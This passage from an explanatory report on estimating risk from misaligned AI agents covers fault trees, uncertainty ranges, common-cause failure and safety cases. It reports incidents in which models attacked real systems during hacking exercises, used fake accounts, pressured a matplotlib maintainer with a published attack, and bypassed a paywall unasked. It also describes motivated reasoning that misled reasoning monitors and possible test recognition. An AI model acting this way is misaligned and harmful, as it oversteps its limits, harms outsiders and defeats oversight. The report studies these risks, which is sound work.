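The rate fell by a factor of 200 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. At OpenAI it rose with each new model, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. An expert who assumed that a new model had its predecessor's rate could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate it. The exact figures deserve some caution because Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its reasoning before the exercise ended, which may have lowered its rate, and GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned, correctly, that the results it saw were fabricated.

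Before release, Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 and rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, which attempted delivery far less often in the institute's exercises. Both results could be right, because Anthropic's tests covered many kinds of behaviour. A model can have a good average score on general tests and still behave very badly in one particular situation.

### Disagreement about the cause

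Anthropic had already changed its explanation of similar incidents, so an expert who asked it for the cause in July 2026 and again in September would have received two different answers. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises that a partner company had built for it. It described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness (pressing on with a task even when it could cause harm). It admitted that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from what they said they believed.

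Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis, which they call motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish the task. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records but no increase during training, which it took as a sign that its training tasks did not directly encourage the behaviour. It found no single root cause.

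According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute also disagree about why newer Claude models did better. Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

Suppose an expert expects a new model to commit one harmful act per 10 million tasks if training has fixed the problem, and one per 100,000 if the model merely recognises tests. If the expert considers the two explanations equally likely, the average is about one per 200,000. The true rate would be 50 times lower than this average if training has fixed the problem, and twice as high if the model merely recognises tests. The analyst should therefore record the probability of each explanation and the rate under each, so that the panel can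 update its estimate without starting again if researchers later find out which explanation is right.

### What one incident can tell a panel

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would be about 11% to 35%. The uncertainty is larger because they were not independent. According to UK AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

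Applying the 21% to ordinary work would imply about two million such cases in 10 million tasks, which is absurd. In the exercise, the agent was told to attack a network, had open internet access and sometimes had no permitted solution. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyber attack.

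Anthropic's search for similar cases shows how much a failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one per 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, mainly because the model had little or no opportunity to attack anyone in most of those transcripts. Neither figure is the rate for a customer's coding agent, which has internet access but no instruction to hack.

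Agents have also taken unsanctioned actions in ordinary use, outside hacking exercises. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular programming library, after he rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his decision. Bot Mutiny mentions that Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia during an internal statistics project, though nobody had asked it to. Estimating a rate from these cases would also require the number of comparable tasks that ended well.

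The July incident is more useful for deciding what the estimate should include. A panel can add fake accounts and pressure on outsiders to its fault tree. It also has reason not to treat an agent's successive harmful steps as independent, because an agent that had begun the attack almost never stopped. The panel can also see that some safeguards share a weakness with the agent. Anthropic tested its monitors on an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

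### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a company's agent performs 10 million tasks a year, and a panel has to estimate how many serious losses its misalignment will cause. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Estimate | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 10 million |
| The agent takes a harmful action | 1 task in 1 million | 10 |
| No safeguard or person stops it | 10% | 1 |
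| It causes a serious loss | 5% | 0.05 |

The result is 0.05 serious losses a year, or one every 20 years. But the panel is unsure of all three probabilities. Suppose the 90% range for each runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate.

If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel out. Each range extends one factor of ten in either direction, so if the errors also follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined range extends √3 ≈ 1.73 factors of ten. Since 10^1.73 is about 54, the 90% range for the result runs from 0.05 ÷ 54 to 0.05 × 54, or from about 0.0009 to 2.7 serious losses a year. The company can therefore expect between one loss in about 1,100 years and one every four or five months.

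If the errors move together, none cancel out and the factor is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, so the range runs from 0.00005 to 50 losses a year. At the top of this range, the agent takes 100 harmful actions a year, nothing stops any of them, and half cause a serious loss.

The truth probably lies between these extremes, because some factors affect more than one step. If an agent behaves better in tests than in deployment, its rate of harmful acts will look too low, and if its harmful attempts are also cruder in tests, the safeguards will look too good. Biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5 can both lead an agent to act harmfully and mislead a monitor that reads the reasoning. An analyst who simulates the result should therefore ask the experts whether they would raise their other estimates if they learned that one was ten times too low.

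The expected number of losses is also much higher than the middle estimate of 0.05. If the errors are independent and the two percentages are capped at 100%, it is about 0.66 a year, or 13 times the middle estimate, because the high possibilities raise the average far more than the low ones reduce it. An insurer who priced a policy on 0.05 would probably lose money, even if the panel's ranges were perfectly calibrated.

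### Common-cause failure

A rate of 0.05 serious losses a year can describe very different risks. It could mean that, on average, one customer suffers a serious loss every 20 years, or that 100 customers suffer one at the same time every 2,000 years (100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05). The second pattern is a common-cause failure, which might happen if an update changed how the model behaves and thousands of companies installed it on the same day.

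Data would do little to distinguish the two patterns. A company has a 61% chance of going ten years without a loss if losses are independent, and a more than 99% chance if they are clustered. Ten years without a loss would therefore only slightly favour the clustered pattern, and no model stays in use that long.

A capital rule like the AMA's, which would require a company to cover its 1-in-1,000-year total loss, would handle the two patterns badly. With separate losses, two or more occur in about 0.12% of years, so the company would have to hold enough money for two. With the clustered pattern, the disaster occurs in only 0.05% of years, which is beyond the 99.9% quantile, so the company would not have to hold any money for it. An insurer that covered all 100 customers could go bankrupt while complying with the rule.

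In the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise, allowing for dependence between losses added only 8.3% to capital at the typical bank. Such a small increase is plausible for a bank whose main risks are as different as a fire, a fraud and a payment error, but the figure came from the banks' own models, before the mortgage losses. Copies of one AI agent normally share an origin, so an analyst would have no good reason to apply the banks' 8.3% to them.

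One way to check an estimate is to restate it per model version. If the developer releases four versions a year, one disaster in 2,000 years means that only one version in 8,000 has a flaw that causes 100 serious losses. Given how much behaviour varied among the eight models in the institute's exercises, few experts are likely to feel confident that such flaws are so rare. If they consider one version in 200 more realistic, such a disaster would happen every 50 years on average, and the expected number of losses would be two a year, 40 times the original estimate.

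The number of losses in each disaster needs a separate estimate. It depends on how many customers use the same version and how quickly the developer can withdraw that version. If a flaw harms ten customers an hour, withdrawing the version after one hour instead of ten reduces the losses from 100 to ten. Releasing an update to 1% of customers first also limits the damage, if the flaw appears before the update reaches the rest.

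### How developers describe the risk

Developers publish risk reports and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026 for the model Claude Mythos Preview, sets out a threat model and specific pathways to harm. Anthropic stated its conclusion in words, which *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* quotes as "overall risk is very low, but higher than for previous models."

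A statement that risk is "very low" but "higher" than before is hard to use or check. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and "higher" could mean 10% higher or ten times as high. If a serious incident happens, nobody can say whether the rating was wrong. The statement does at least give the direction of the change, and it is no more precise than the evidence allows.

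The details behind the words are more useful to an outside panel. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system, against deliberate attacks. That would affect the illustrative estimate's 10% figure for harmful actions that nothing stops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before using the model more widely inside the company, but acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use.

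After the hacking incidents, Anthropic rated the models' behaviour on a colour scale from red to green and called the ratings subjective, but it gave percentages for what it could measure. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI has also published rates in the September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite. One section forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating the work that OpenAI's staff give its coding agent, and it gives a percentage for how often the model's reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation. Rates from realistic work are a better basis for the first step of an estimate than rates from hacking exercises. But a rate of some behaviour per task is not a probability of serious loss, which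 also depends on the safeguards and on what the agent can reach.

### The dispute over giving numbers

The main argument against publishing a figure such as 0.05 a year is that people will treat it as a measurement, when it is the product of three guessed probabilities. Readers may also repeat it without the range. A developer has an interest in a low figure and could get one without making any implausible claim. Halving each of the three probabilities would stay well within the panel's ranges and lower the result from 0.05 to about 0.006.

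The figure also covers only the routes to failure that someone has thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that before its incidents, it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A probability calculated at the time would have left out this kind of failure. Admitting that the probability was unknown might then have led to more caution than reporting a small one.

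Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scenarios without estimates cannot support trade-offs between risks, costs and benefits. They also point out that most published attempts to measure AI risk measure what an AI model can do, which is an input to a risk estimate but does not establish how likely or how large the harm would be. They propose that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

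Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. But those industries can calculate much of the risk from the design and failure records of individual parts, and the paper notes that developers have no such blueprint of an AI model's internal logic. It also cites finance as a field where modelling has reduced risk. The Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) is a less encouraging precedent, because supervisors abandoned it partly because they could not compare its figures.

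A stronger argument for numbers is that deciding whether to release an agent implies an estimate of the risk, even if nobody states one. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $20 million a year and a serious loss would cost $100 million. If the developer weighs only these two amounts and releases the agent, it is acting as if it expected fewer than 0.2 serious losses a year. Stating the estimate lets other people challenge it.

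The strength of each side's case depends on what the estimate is for. A company comparing two safeguards needs only the ratio of the risks under each, and many of the uncertainties affect both risks in the same way. The company needs an estimate of the absolute risk to show that an agent meets a limit of one serious loss in 1,000 years, and the evidence is far too weak to support one. A regulator that accepted such an estimate as proof would mostly be rewarding optimistic assumptions.

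### Ranges, reverse stress tests and safety cases

Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, and a range can still be enough to make some decisions. Suppose a safeguard would halve the share of harmful actions that get through, and each serious loss costs $100 million. At the bottom of the range for independent errors, the safeguard saves about $46,000 a year, so it's worth buying at any lower annual price. It saves $2.5 million a year at the middle estimate of 0.05 losses a year, and $33 million at the expected number of 0.66. A company that used only the middle estimate would reject a safeguard costing $10 million a year, even though it would save more than three times its cost on average.

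A reverse stress test, which banks also use, starts from an unacceptable outcome and works backwards to what could cause it. For the agent in the example, that outcome could be a year with 100 serious losses. If 5% of unstopped harmful actions cause a serious loss, 100 losses would require 2,000 unstopped harmful actions. With safeguards that miss 10% of harmful actions, the agent would have to take 20,000 of them, or one per 500 tasks. If the safeguards failed completely, one harmful action per 5,000 tasks would be enough.

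The company can then ask whether that could happen. An agent that attempted harm in 60% of difficult cases, as Mythos 5 did in the simulated exercises, would attempt it in one task in 500 if about one task in 300 put it in a similar situation. The company can examine its customers' tasks to see how many do, and check how soon its monitors would notice the increase. These checks require no agreement on how likely the disaster is. Because they don't estimate that probability, an insurer can't use them to set a premium, and a company can't use them to decide which of several disasters to spend money on first.

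A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a coding agent might include the claims that the agent cannot reach payment systems, that a separate program blocks changes to logs, and that staff can shut the agent down within minutes. A reviewer can challenge each claim. Touzet and colleagues consider safety cases valuable but no substitute for a risk model, because safety cases aren't meant to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases.

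A study of five industries, including nuclear power and finance, found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed requirements for the events they consider unacceptable. An AI company could do the same by denying an agent any access to payment systems, however small the estimated risk. Fixed rules are attractive for misalignment because they do not depend on knowing why an agent misbehaves. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

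The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and they had been told they were, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A panel assessing an agent behind such a barrier still has to estimate how often people set the barrier up incorrectly. That is ordinary human error, on which companies have far more data than on misalignment.
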